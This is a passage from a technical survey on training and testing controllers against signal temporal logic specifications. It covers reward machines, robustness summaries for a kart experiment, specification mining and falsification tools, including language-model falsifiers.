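*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) deals with both difficulties by turning the formula into a timetable. Take the task "reach A and reach B, both within 160 steps". The formula doesn't specify the order or the exact times, so the program chooses them, for instance A at step 35 and B at step 120, which turns the task into a list of goals. The controller's input includes the timetable, the current step, and flags that record which goals it has completed and which rules it has broken. PPO's reward combines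 the distance to the current goal, 20 points for each completed goal, 20 for finishing without a violation, and a penalty for violations. When the trained controller runs, the program samples many timetables and picks the one with the highest PPO value estimate.

The group then removed parts of the method on ten tasks with a simple moving point. The percentages are averages over seven seeds.

| Memory added to the input | Reward | Success rate |
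|---|---|---|
| Step count and flags | robustness only | 11.7% |
| Step count and flags | robustness, violation penalty | 46.9% |
| Step count and flags | robustness, violation penalty, distance | 84.6% |
| Step count only | robustness, violation penalty, distance | 47.5% |
| None | robustness, violation penalty, distance | 11.4% |
| Full method | full reward | 89.0% |

Memory without intermediate rewards achieves almost nothing, and neither do intermediate rewards without memory.

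TGPO's advantage over older methods grows with the difficulty of the system. On the moving point, the method of Aksaray and colleagues reached 84.1%, close to the 87.5% of TGPO's best version. TGPO reached 86.5% on a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, while most alternatives stayed below 10%. The comparison favoured the alternatives, which were scored on the best of ten attempts from each start, while TGPO had only one attempt.

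TGPO still relies on hand-chosen numbers. The violation penalty is 3 in three of the environments, 3.5 in another and 1.5 for the four-legged robot, so the reward is still an approximation of the formula, though a closer one. The method also excludes formulas that contain "or" or the pattern "always eventually". The Maryland track rule contains both, since its "if" is equivalent to an "or".

### Reward machines

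A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that tracks a task's progress and sets the reward for each stage. The controller's input includes the current stage, which gives it the memory it otherwise lacks. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues built one for a cart that balances a pole and has to visit region A, then move to region B and stay there. The reward is 1 point per step at first, 2 once the cart has reached A, and 10 while it is in B.

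In some of the ten training runs, the controller stayed in A and earned around 800 points per episode, while successful runs reached about 3,000. Unlike the kart's long cut in the invented example, which is the highest-reward route, staying in A earns far less than going to B. The reward therefore favours the right behaviour, but a cart that earns 2 points safely in A has to risk dropping the pole before it can find the 10 points in B. The group wrote an STL formula for being stuck, meaning that the cart stays on A's side for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. They ended any episode in which this happened, and all ten runs then reached about 3,000 points.

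That machine was drawn by hand, with STL describing some of the events. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai derive the machine from the formula itself, including its time limits. Each time a condition with a deadline takes effect, the machine starts a clock. For the track rule, a clock would start when the kart leaves the road and stop when it returns, and the controller's input would include the elapsed time.

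In the worked example, a system must stay between positions 3 and 5 and, whenever it leaves, return within one time unit. The full reward is 0.1 per step. At position 3.1, just inside the boundary, the machine treats the measurement as noisy and assigns a 60% chance to "inside" and 40% to "outside". Half of that 40% goes to a new clock and half goes back to watching for later departures. This near miss immediately lowers the reward to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, because only the 0.2 under the clock is still pending the system's return. Two observations later, the clock has passed its limit with a weight of 0.1 still pending. The machine marks this weight as permanently failed, which limits the reward for every later step to at most 0.09.

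Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai compared reward machines with PPO rewarded by robustness in five simulated environments, from the cart and pole to a dexterous robotic hand. They gave the robustness-trained controllers memory by supplying the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Each method had 400,000 training steps and five seeds. One task was to visit two regions in order while avoiding unsafe areas. The reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1, and the alternatives were competitive only in the robot arm environment. A harder task also required the controller to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit to either region. The alternatives did much worse on this task, even with the 500-step history, while the reward machines stayed at or near the best possible rate.

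The group also proves that a controller with the maximum possible return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. The proof doesn't cover a controller with a return of 0.98, and a finite number of runs cannot show that the return is exactly 1. In practice, the memory also limits how many pending deadlines the machine can track. It held 50 in these experiments, and the machine counts any beyond that as failures.

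### Whether to merge reward and specification

The case for merging begins with the reward, which is a second translation of the requirement and which the Maryland loop does not check separately before training. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) describes a robot that had to move into an upright pose. Controllers trained on several manually designed rewards never reached that pose. The paper claims only that finding a hand-written reward that works is not straightforward, not that none exists. The successful method let the designer state constraints and adjusted their weights automatically during training. Applied to the kart, such a method would increase the penalty for driving on dirt for as long as the kart kept breaking the track rule, so nobody would have to find the value 0.24.

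Language models may make that search easier. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* used Codex, OpenAI's coding system, to iteratively develop the hand-designed rewards in its comparison. On some tasks, the choice of reward also matters less than this dispute suggests. Meng and Fan trained the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a hand-crafted reward, with robustness, and with a plain pass or fail, and none was consistently best across six tasks. Their method, which adjusts the network directly along the slope of the robustness, gained 10 to 40% on the three harder tasks. However, it needs a differentiable model of the system, which a game console's emulator doesn't supply.

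Sakano, however, expects rewards fitted closely to a formula to produce brittle controllers. This is plausible, since such a controller may do badly outside its simulator, but the slides include no experiment to support it. Separating the reward from the formula also helps when regulators revise the formula, because they can re-evaluate the recorded drives immediately, whereas a controller trained on the old formula may need retraining first.

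Mistakes in the formula are a more serious reason to keep the reward separate from it. The Maryland track rule, for example, tolerates repeated 60-step trips across the grass. A controller trained on a separate reward would exploit this gap only by coincidence. If the formula is part of the reward and the grass saves time, training pushes the controller towards these trips, and the check passes every drive. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025) write in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation* that specifying properties in temporal logic "inherently prevents mismatches" between intended and learned behaviour, which is true only if the formula expresses the intention.

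After the reward and the formula are merged, fresh runs still give a valid estimate of how often a controller satisfies the formula. TGPO's 61.6% on the four-legged robot shows that this measurement is still needed when a controller was trained on the formula. However, merging removes an independent check on the formula itself. A separately written reward is another attempt to express the same requirement, so a drive that earns a high reward but fails the formula gives a reason to look for a mistake in one of them.

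The Maryland group only partly separates the reward from the requirements. After the first check, the designers added a speeding penalty that grows with the excess over the limit, and a larger penalty for staying off the track for long periods. Both penalties follow the formulas closely, and further rounds of adjusting the reward in response to the report would bring it closer still. This is probably the best choice for the speed limit, because a penalty at each step expresses "always below 90" well and needs no memory. But for deadlines and ordered goals, the results favour deriving the reward from the formula.

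A designer can do that and still keep some formulas for the check alone. In a highway simulation, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained with formulas that span at most 10 steps, such as "too close to the car in front for 10 steps". They evaluated the finished controllers with formulas that span 100 steps, such as one requiring a sustained stretch in the right-hand lane. They did this because the robustness of a long formula is a poor guide while the episode is still running. It also means that the final check does not simply repeat the training reward.

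## Measuring recorded runs against the requirements

The check takes a finished controller and produces a table of robustness values. In the Maryland kart experiment, the table has 100 rows, one for each drive, and three columns, one for each formula. Before a program can fill in the table, someone has to choose the conditions for the runs and turn the raw recordings into the signals that the formulas use. Mistakes at either step change the values even if the controller and the formulas stay the same.

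### Starting conditions

Sakano and colleagues used 100 kart drives because their software could process that many in a reasonable time. All the drives start from the same point. Their TurtleBot also starts every run from one point, the centre of its map, but its goal is random.

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) show how strongly a result can depend on such choices. They tested two controllers that fold a shirt with two robot arms, running each controller five times from each of five starting arrangements. The controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who happened to give one controller the easy arrangements and the other the hard ones would have concluded that the first was far better.

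After the lab was reorganised, the group retested the 72% controller from four of the same starting arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from those arrangements, but it failed all eight new ones. Because the arrangements matched, the group could suspect a change in the surroundings rather than an unlucky set of starts.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down the success criteria beforehand and alternating between controllers within one session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup back on the table and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and one called it a success. A formula would have settled the disagreement only if its author had already decided whether the cup must stay upright.

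A fair comparison takes much less effort in a simulator, because the designer can save one list of starting points and goals and use it for every controller.

### From positions to signals

A raw kart trace contains only positions and times. Speed is the distance between consecutive positions divided by the elapsed time, and acceleration is the change in speed divided by the elapsed time. Heading is the direction from one position to the next. Suppose the kart is at (0, 0), (20, 0) and (39, 6), in metres, at one-second intervals. Its speed hardly changes, from 20 to 19.9 metres per second, but its heading goes from 0 to 0.31 radians, which is a turn rate of 0.31 radians per second.

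Calculating changes by subtracting consecutive samples can produce violations that never happened. A kart whose heading goes from 3.1 to −3.1 radians has turned by only 0.08, because angles wrap round after a full circle, but plain subtraction gives −6.2. Small position errors can also cause large speed errors. If two positions a tenth of a second apart are each wrong by 10 centimetres in opposite directions, the computed speed is wrong by 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h. Position errors mostly affect real robots, because an emulator supplies the kart's position directly. Recording can also hide violations, since a brief peak between two samples does not appear in the trace.

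Units need the same care. Sakano and colleagues first gave the kart's speed limit as 900 metres per minute (54 km/h), then as 90 km/h in the revised paper. Both versions report a worst violation of −12, although a different limit or unit should have changed that figure, so it is unclear how far the kart exceeded the limit.

### Four summaries of a column

With the signals ready, a program evaluates each of the m formulas on each of the N traces, which fills an N-by-m table. Besides the satisfaction rate, the Maryland group summarises each column with three numbers:

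- The Total Robustness Value (TRV) is the sum of the column.
- The Largest Robustness Value (LRV) is, despite its name, the smallest number in the column, so it gives the worst violation if there is one.
- The Average Violation Robustness Value (AVRV) is the average of the negative numbers alone.

Two controllers with the same satisfaction rate can differ in the other three measures. The values below are invented margins under a speed limit, in km/h, for ten drives by each controller.

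| Controller | Robustness in ten drives | Satisfaction rate | TRV | Mean | LRV | AVRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 2, 5, 3, 4, 2, 3, −1, −1 | 80% | 24 | 2.4 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 30, 25, 28, 22, 27, 31, 24, 29, −4, −20 | 80% | 192 | 19.2 | −20 | −12 |

Controller A always drives close to the speed limit and twice exceeds it by 1 km/h. Controller B usually drives slowly but once exceeds the limit by 20 km/h. B's TRV is eight times as high because its slow drives outweigh the one dangerous drive. A regulator worried about speeding would probably still prefer A.

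This happened with the real kart. Before the redesign, 70 of its 100 drives broke the speed limit, with an average violation of −11.45, yet the mean over all drives was −0.13. The 30 drives that passed must have had an average margin of about 26. Sakano and colleagues class a TRV between −1 and 0 as marginal and anything above 0 as good. If the passing drives had been 1 km/h slower on average, the mean would have been 0.17, and the controller would have been classed as good despite speeding in 70% of its drives.

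Those bands also require TRV to be a mean. The first version of the paper defines it as a sum and reports −13 for this column, while the revised version reports −0.13, which is the same total divided by 100. If the sum were used, the same result would be rated poor instead of marginal. The mean is better because a sum grows with the number of drives.

LRV and AVRV are more useful for judging safety, but both can be misleading. LRV can only fall or stay the same as the number of drives increases, so comparing one controller's worst of 100 drives with another's worst of 1,000 is unfair to the second. AVRV can get worse when the controller improves. If a designer repairs B's −4 drive and changes nothing else, AVRV drops from −12 to −20 because only the severe violation remains. AVRV also worsened for the kart's turning rule, from −1.56 to −2.13, even though violations fell from 13 to 5 in 100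 drives.

The name LRV comes from a different use, predicting accidents from a car's sensor data. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) had ten formulas vote on each trace. Total Robustness Voting adds up the ten robustness values and predicts an accident unless the total is positive. Largest Robustness Voting (LRV) follows the formula whose robustness has the largest absolute value. Nesterini and colleagues scaled every variable from 0 to 1 so that each would have the same weight.

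The Maryland group instead applies one formula to many traces and takes the minimum. This change was necessary for a safety check because, under the original rule, B's LRV would be 31, the margin of its most cautious drive.

Even the scores in a single column can be on different scales. Kress-Gazit and colleagues checked robot arms pushing a bowl against the rule "always (contact > 100 implies height > 0.25)", which should keep the robot's hand from touching the table. The contact sensor reads about 20 when nothing touches it, so a run in which the hand never reaches the bowl scores about 80. When the hand does make contact, the run scores close to 0 whether it passes or fails, because the height margin is a fraction of one unit. The mean of this column would therefore mostly measure how often the robot missed the bowl. The group instead plotted all the values, which shows the two clusters.

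A column for the whole task can also hide partial success. One controller in the same study flipped and served a pancake in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It struggled to get the pancake off the surface afterwards. The group found this with a checklist that a person filled in during each run. A separate formula for each stage would give a designer the same information automatically, if the robot's sensors can detect each stage.

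### Letting the traces fill in the numbers

In the requirements described so far, a regulator fixed every number before the check. The first Maryland experiment instead used parametric STL, which can leave numbers in a requirement unspecified, and the program TeLEx chose values for them to fit a recorded drive.

Jha, Tiwari and colleagues (2017) designed TeLEx for systems that are unsafe to push into failure, such as a self-driving car on a public road. TeLEx needs only a fixed set of good traces, an approach that Bartocci, Mateis and Nesterini call passive mining in their 2022 survey. The method of Jin and colleagues, by contrast, needs a simulator in which to search for counterexamples, and methods that learn to separate good traces from bad ones need examples of both.

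A formula learned only from good traces can be too weak to be useful. A paper in *Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design 2020* explains that the possible formulas range from "true", which allows every trace, to one that allows only the recorded traces. Maximising robustness doesn't solve this problem, because it can favour weaker formulas. For the speeds 70, 85, 92 and 88, the rule "always, speed ≤ 1000" has a robustness of 908, while the much more informative "always, speed ≤ 92" has a robustness of 0.

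Minimising the absolute value of robustness would favour 92, but Jha and colleagues reject this for two reasons. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the search should end, which causes trouble for gradient-based methods. An approximate answer could also fall slightly on the wrong side, such as 91.99, and the drive would then violate the formula meant to describe it.

They replace robustness with a measure called tightness. For a single comparison with margin r, it is

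1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β is at least 1. The result is negative when r is negative, 0 when r is 0, and positive when r is positive. It rises steeply just above 0 and then falls away, and a larger β moves the peak closer to 0. "Always" takes the lowest tightness among the readings, as it does with robustness. The table applies this to the four speeds with β = 10, leaving out a constant factor for the length of the interval.

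| Limit | Robustness | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | −1 | −2.72 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 |
| 92.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.033 |
| 1000 | 908 | 0.001 |

TeLEx would therefore choose a limit just above 92. When the blank is a time, the interval factor favours long intervals for "always" and short ones for "eventually". When there are several traces, TeLEx maximises the lowest tightness among them. The measure is smooth enough for gradient-based search, which was 30 to 100 times faster than gradient-free search in the group's tests.

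TeLEx fills in only the blanks in a formula, so a person has to write the rest. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) used it on 20 paths around an obstacle and tried three templates, from a limit on one coordinate to a pair of boxes with an unknown switching time. The researchers also had to give a range for each blank.

### Three properties of one kart drive

Sakano's slides from 2025 show three formulas that TeLEx completed for the kart:

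| Question | Template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the kart go while turning? | always[0,72] (turn rate above 0.5 or below −0.5 implies speed < a) | a = 44.16 |
| When does it reach a speed of 20? | eventually[0,a] speed > 20 | a = 32.005 |
| How long does the turn last? | always[a,b] turn rate < −0.5 | a = 42.001, b = 64.999 |

According to the three formulas, the kart never exceeds 44.16 metres per second in a turn, reaches 20 metres per second by second 32, and spends about 23 seconds in one long turn. The printed output has only one entry for the trace result, so the 44.16 figure describes a single drive. For the third formula, the group restricted a to the first 50 seconds and b to the time after that, so whoever wrote the template must already have known that the kart was turning at second 50.

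The first formula has a robustness of 0.004. TeLEx completes the formula by setting the limit just above the highest speed it finds, so it should produce a robustness near 0 for both careful and reckless drivers. The robustness of a completed formula therefore doesn't measure how well the kart satisfied its specification, although the slides present it that way. Jha and colleagues treat a value near 0 as the goal, and all five properties they extracted from 221 seconds of real driving had a robustness of 0.005 or less.

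The slides require that the kart's maximum speed in a turn "should be kept low". Since this sets no numerical limit, the mined value of 44.16 metres per second neither passes nor fails. If a regulator sets the limit at 50, the kart passes with a margin of 5.84, and if the limit is 40, it fails by 4.16. For a rule with one threshold, the mined value gives the same information as an ordinary check, but the regulator can change the limit without evaluating the traces again. Jin and colleagues call such results "as-is" properties and have a designer judge whether they are acceptable.

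They also suggest using the properties mined from one version of a controller to test the next. This can reveal unintended changes, but a formula mined from a single drive is too tight. Two drives by the same random controller are equally likely to have the higher top speed, so an unchanged controller would fail the test about half the time. If the limit were mined from 100 drives, the next drive would exceed it about 1% of the time.

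TeLEx treats every trace as a positive example, that is, as correct behaviour. If one drive includes a corner taken at 60 metres per second, TeLEx raises the mined limit to 60 without warning that anything went wrong.

Mined values are useful for catching mistakes in the data. A speed of 44.16 metres per second is 159 km/h, far above anything in the later experiment, where the worst drive exceeded a stated limit of 90 by 12. A turn rate of at least 0.5 in magnitude for 23 seconds adds up to 11.5, which in radians would be nearly two full circles. Either the units are wrong or they aren't the usual ones. The long turn also has a negative rate, so the group's later turning rule may miss turns like it.

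### Choosing runs when each one is expensive

Repeating the same start a hundred times is practical for a kart in an emulator, but on a real robot, someone may have to reset the scene after every run. In *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021) developed a way to choose a limited number of runs that show how robustness varies over a whole range of conditions. Besides finding violations, they want to know where the controller passes comfortably and where it only just passes.

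The procedure begins with a small set of conditions spread evenly over the range. A program runs them, computes their robustness and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested conditions and gives a variance for each prediction. It then scores every candidate for the next run by its expected prediction error:

α · e² + (1 − α) · s²

Here s² is the variance at the candidate. The program estimates the error e² by leaving out one completed run at a time, predicting it from the others and squaring the difference. Each candidate is given the e² of the nearest completed run. The program runs the candidate with the highest score, updates the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

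Suppose one candidate has e² = 16 and s² = 1 because the model was badly wrong nearby, and a second has e² = 1 and s² = 9 because it lies far from any completed run. With α = 0.5 the scores are 8.5 and 5, so the program chooses the first candidate. With α = 0.2 they are 4 and 7.4, so it chooses the second. The program raises α when its last prediction was worse than expected and lowers it when the prediction was better.

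Innes and Ramamoorthy also use a smoother version of robustness, which is easier to model. When a run breaks an "always" rule, this version averages the shortfalls over all steps instead of taking the worst. Ignoring rescaling, a run with speeds of 70, 85, 92 and 88 under a limit of 90 scores −0.5, while a run at a constant 92 scores −2. Ordinary robustness is −2 for both runs.

The experiments compared the adaptive method with random and evenly spread runs on three simulated tasks, using budgets of 10 to 200 runs and measuring the model's error at 1,000 test points. In the first task, a robot arm had to reach a cube within a second. The adaptive method was the most accurate at most budgets. With 50 runs, it found the arc-shaped region that the arm could reach and the dead zone close to the robot's base, while the other two methods missed the shape.

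The adaptive runs lost their advantage over evenly spread ones when the arm had to carry cubes weighing 20 to 70 grams. Robustness was flat up to about 35 grams, then jumped repeatedly as heavier cubes slipped at different stages, and was flat again from 60 grams. The type of Gaussian process used models robustness as equally smooth everywhere, so the adaptive runs did only about as well as the evenly spread ones, though both still beat random runs.

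The third task is closest to the Maryland loop, because its controller came from reinforcement learning. The controller knocks a puck towards a target. The researchers tested it on a more slippery table than the one it had trained on, with friction of 0.06 instead of 0.1. The adaptive method did worse than evenly spread runs for the first 50 to 60 runs, then did better. As expected, the puck often slid off the far side of the table. The model also showed an unexpected patch of failures where the target was nearly level with the puck in one direction but far away in the other. A designer could use this model to choose conditions for retraining.

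The program deliberately favours conditions where robustness is hard to predict, so the share of adaptive runs that pass is not an estimate of the satisfaction rate. A tester has to estimate that rate from the model's predictions over the whole range of conditions or from a separate random sample. The method also assumes that each condition always gives the same robustness value. The kart's random controller gives a different value on every drive, so a tester would need several drives from each starting point or a model that allows for this variation.

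## Searching for violations and training on what is found

Innes and Ramamoorthy choose runs that show how robustness varies across a range of conditions. A designer who mainly wants to know whether a controller can fail should look for its worst run instead. This search is called falsification, and a run that violates the specification is a counterexample. The Maryland loop does not include such a search.

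### Turning the check into a search

Let x be the starting conditions of a run and u the disturbances during it, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of another vehicle. Falsification looks for the x and u that minimise

ρ(φ, trace(x, u))

where φ is the specification and ρ is the robustness of the resulting trace. The search stops as soon as ρ is negative. Robustness gives it a direction that a plain pass or fail would not. If one run stays 20 km/h below the speed limit and another comes within 5 km/h of it, the conditions of the faster run are the better place to look next.

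A disturbance can change at any moment, so testers describe it with a few numbers and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must satisfy "always[0,20] speed ≤ 120". The driver's behaviour is described by seven throttle values and three brake values, spread evenly over 50 seconds, so the search covers ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three values and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, which gives a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the rule.

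A tester cannot choose a camera-guided controller's inputs this freely, because what the camera records depends on where the controller has already driven. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) therefore search over environments, and the simulator produces the sensor readings. An environment here is everything outside the system that can affect a run.

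For the kart, the environment could include its starting position, heading and speed. Because the controller samples its actions at random, a tester would have to average several drives from each start, which multiplies the number of drives needed. Making the controller always take its most probable action would reduce that number, but the tester would then be testing a slightly different controller.

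### One search method, step by step

The cross-entropy method is among the simplest ways to carry out the search. It does not model the system. It only keeps a probability distribution over the inputs and moves that distribution towards inputs that gave low robustness:

1. Choose a normal distribution over the inputs, with a mean and a spread (the standard deviation).
2. Draw a batch of inputs from it, simulate each one and compute its robustness.
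3. Keep the few inputs with the lowest robustness.
4. Replace the mean and spread with those of the inputs just kept.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a run violates the specification or the budget runs out.

In an invented example, the kart breaks a rule only if it starts at a heading between 18 and 22 degrees to the right of the road. Below 18 degrees, its robustness is 18 minus the heading. The search draws five headings per round and keeps two.

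| Round | Mean | Spread | Headings tried | Robustness | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −12, −4, 3, 8, 14 | 30, 22, 15, 10, 4 | 8, 14 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 7, 9, 11, 13, 16 | 11, 9, 7, 5, 2 | 13, 16 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 12.5, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 5.5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 16, 17 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 15.8, 16.2, 16.5, 16.9, 17.3 | 2.2, 1.8, 1.5, 1.1, 0.7 | 16.9, 17.3 |

The search quickly finds the right direction but then stalls because the spread shrinks faster than the mean advances. In the fifth round, the mean is 17.1 and the spread is only 0.2, so a draw would have to land 4.5 spreads above the mean to reach 18. Larger batches or a minimum spread make stalling less likely.

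CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) avoids the problem differently. It also draws batches from a normal distribution and favours the best candidates, but it controls the size of its steps separately. If the mean keeps moving in the same direction, as it does here, CMA-ES lengthens the steps. It also learns which inputs to change together, such as more throttle with less brake. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ForeSee, a tool in the annual ARCH-COMP falsification competition, offers only CMA-ES because its developers found that it outperformed other optimisers.

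### Other families of search

Several other methods also simulate one complete run after another. Simulated annealing changes a single candidate at random and sometimes accepts a worse result, though less often as the search goes on. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates towards the best points found so far. Evolutionary algorithms combine and mutate candidates, and they can handle non-numeric choices, such as the type of an obstacle.

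When simulation is slow, it can help to learn a faster approximation of the system. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of robustness, usually a Gaussian process, which Innes and Ramamoorthy also use. Elimelech and colleagues caution that its performance can drop sharply on complex specifications, where robustness may not vary smoothly. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) instead train a neural network to imitate the whole system, including the controller. They use existing adversarial attack tools to find counterexamples in the network, then replay each one on the real system. If the real system meets the requirement, the counterexample came from an error in the network, so the program excludes it and searches again.

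Planning methods build a run piece by piece. They simulate a short stretch, save the state and branch from it with different disturbances, which produces a tree of possible runs. This works well for rules that a run can break partway through, such as a speed limit, but poorly for a rule like "eventually reach the goal", which every run fails until it reaches the goal. Elimelech and colleagues adapt planning to this second kind of rule by branching between environments. Each step makes a small change to the environment and re-simulates only the part of the run that the change affects.

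A falsifier can itself be a learned controller, trained by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that make the tested controller fail. This works well for long runs because the falsifier learns how to respond to the system rather than learning a fixed list of inputs. However, someone has to train a new falsifier for every system.

### What a failed search shows

The car's 120 km/h rule shows that an unsuccessful search can be weak evidence that no violation exists. In the 2025 competition, random sampling had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each and never broke the rule, although holding the throttle fully open breaks it. Full throttle exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so the violating inputs fill a very small part of the ten-dimensional range, and random draws almost never land there.

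Guidance does not always help. The competition tool ATheNA combines robustness with hints that an engineer writes for each rule. Its hint for this rule favoured a high throttle and a low brake, but the tool still failed in all ten attempts. It uses simulated annealing, which probably came close to the extreme values without reaching them.

Black-box search can miss the failures of controllers with neural networks in the same way. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, tested two simulated systems whose neural networks imitate conventional controllers. They approximated the whole closed loop with linear equations at points along each run. They then worked backwards through these equations from the moment closest to a violation to calculate how to change the disturbance at every earlier moment. This search always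 found violations in cases where the black-box methods found none. It requires more access than the Maryland regulators have, and the original version works only for networks whose response is smooth.

A failed search shows only that one method found no violation within one budget and one range of inputs. For example, if the tester never varies the kart's starting speed, no optimiser will find a failure that occurs only at other speeds.

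A reported counterexample also needs checking, but this is much easier because anyone can replay it. Khandait and colleagues replay the competitors' counterexamples with a separate program. The program rejected some from the tool FalCAuN, which checks signals only at fixed sampling points and misses what happens between them. It also rejected some valid inputs because the file format had rounded a throttle angle of just under 61.2 degrees up to 61.2, which is forbidden.

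### How good the search programs are

The most successful tool in the 2025 competition was FReaK, which learns a linear model that approximates the system. It computes all the states the model can reach and uses an optimiser to pick the least robust run among them. FReaK then tries that run on the real system and, if the system passes, uses the new data to improve the model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used 21 specifications for comparison, and FReaK had the best competition result on 20 of them. It found a violation of each of those 20 in all ten attempts, in most cases with fewer than ten simulations on average.

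In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published a falsifier that replaces the optimiser with a language model. The model receives the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts and their robustness values. It generates a new set of inputs, a simulator runs them, and the result goes into the next prompt.

The prompt also contains the measured outputs and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness. For kart speeds of 70, 85, 92 and 88 under a limit of 90, the critical time is the third reading. The critical time is less obvious when operators are nested. Suppose a kart that leaves the track must return within one step, and its distances inside the edge at steps 0 to 5 are 3, 1, −2, −1, 2 and 4 metres. The kart breaks the rule by leaving at step 2, but the robustness of −1 comes from its distance at step 3, when it should have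 been back on the track. Step 3 is therefore the critical time, and pushing the kart further out at that step would lower the robustness.

With GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, the falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 specifications. The table gives the average number of simulations over successful attempts, and the success rate if any of the ten attempts failed.

| Rule | FReaK | Language model | Random sampling |
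|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays at or below 120 km/h | 4.8 | 1.0 | none found |
| Car's speed stays below 50 if engine speed is low | 6.2 | 4.7 | 251.3 |
| All gaps in a line of five cars stay above 7.5 | 110.5 | 9.0 | 338.1 (7 of 10) |
| Car stays in first gear for a minimum time | 8.7 | none found | 923.0 (1 of 10) |
| Magnet settles after each change of target | 2.0 | 97.0 (1 of 10) | 38.6 |
| Steam condenser's pressure stays in range | 45.1 | none found | not run |

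The language model had at most 100 simulations per attempt, while the other tools had 1,500, so its success rates might have been higher with an equal budget. On six specifications it found a violation with its first simulation in every attempt, before it had any results to learn from, which an ordinary optimiser can do only by luck.

Much of this advantage comes from the variable names. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5 nano only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the 120 km/h rule and failed in one attempt out of ten. After they added the formula and the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it succeeded every time, with an average of 1.4 simulations. The names helped less with a harder rule, which requires the car to stay below 35 km/h for the first four seconds if the engine speed stays low. The names alone reduced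 the average only from 42.6 to 33.9 simulations. Adding the measured outputs brought it to 15.3, and adding the critical time brought it to 9.7.

These experiments don't separate reasoning from memory. The names that let a model reason about a car also let it recognise a public benchmark, and the competition's reports print ATheNA's hints for each rule. A fairer test would use a system that was unpublished when the model's training ended.

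For learned controllers, the results are also much weaker than the total of 14 suggests. Neural networks control the magnet and the steam condenser, which account for four of the 21 specifications. The language model found violations of one of these immediately and of another in a single attempt, but never found violations of the other two. The condenser's input can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and its name doesn't indicate which small variation causes a violation. FReaK found violations of all four specifications.

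The language model also never found a violation of two of the four gear rules, although it found violations of the other two in every attempt. A gear is a whole number, so robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 and does little to guide the model's search. The Maryland track rule has the same problem, so a search on the kart should use the distance to the track's edge instead of the type of surface.

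The language model also takes far longer to choose each input. GPT-5 mini averaged 81.8 seconds per iteration on the car, so it makes sense mainly where a simulation is slow or expensive. Larger models with more reasoning generally did better in these tests, and newer ones may improve on the results. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, list a new competition entry that uses GPT-5 and another that trains a falsifier by reinforcement learning. FReaK, the previous year's strongest tool, did not take part in 2026, so the report does not compare the new entries with it.

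### From counterexamples to training data

A counterexample shows a designer where the controller needs more training. Müller and colleagues point out that classical controllers are hard to adapt directly from such examples. But a learned controller can train on them, so the designer can automate part of the loop by training, searching for failures, adding them to the training conditions and training again.

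Müller and colleagues trace this idea through several earlier projects. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues alternated between training a controller and training an adversary to make it fail. In 2020, Wang and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find counterexamples for a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control, and added them to the training scenarios. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta used Bayesian optimisation in a similar way in 2021. In 2022, *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* applied the approach to a simulated car that did not yet control its own steering. The search found dangerous scenarios early in training, and repeated retraining significantly reduced failures and collisions.

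### Asking an expert what to do instead

A counterexample shows what went wrong but not what the controller should have done. If a reliable but slow controller already exists, the designer can get the right action from it. In *Counter-Example Guided Imitation Learning of Feedback Controllers from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dang, Donzé and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to copy such an expert. Training only on recordings of the expert is unreliable, because the network's small mistakes lead to states the expert never visited, where the network makes larger mistakes.

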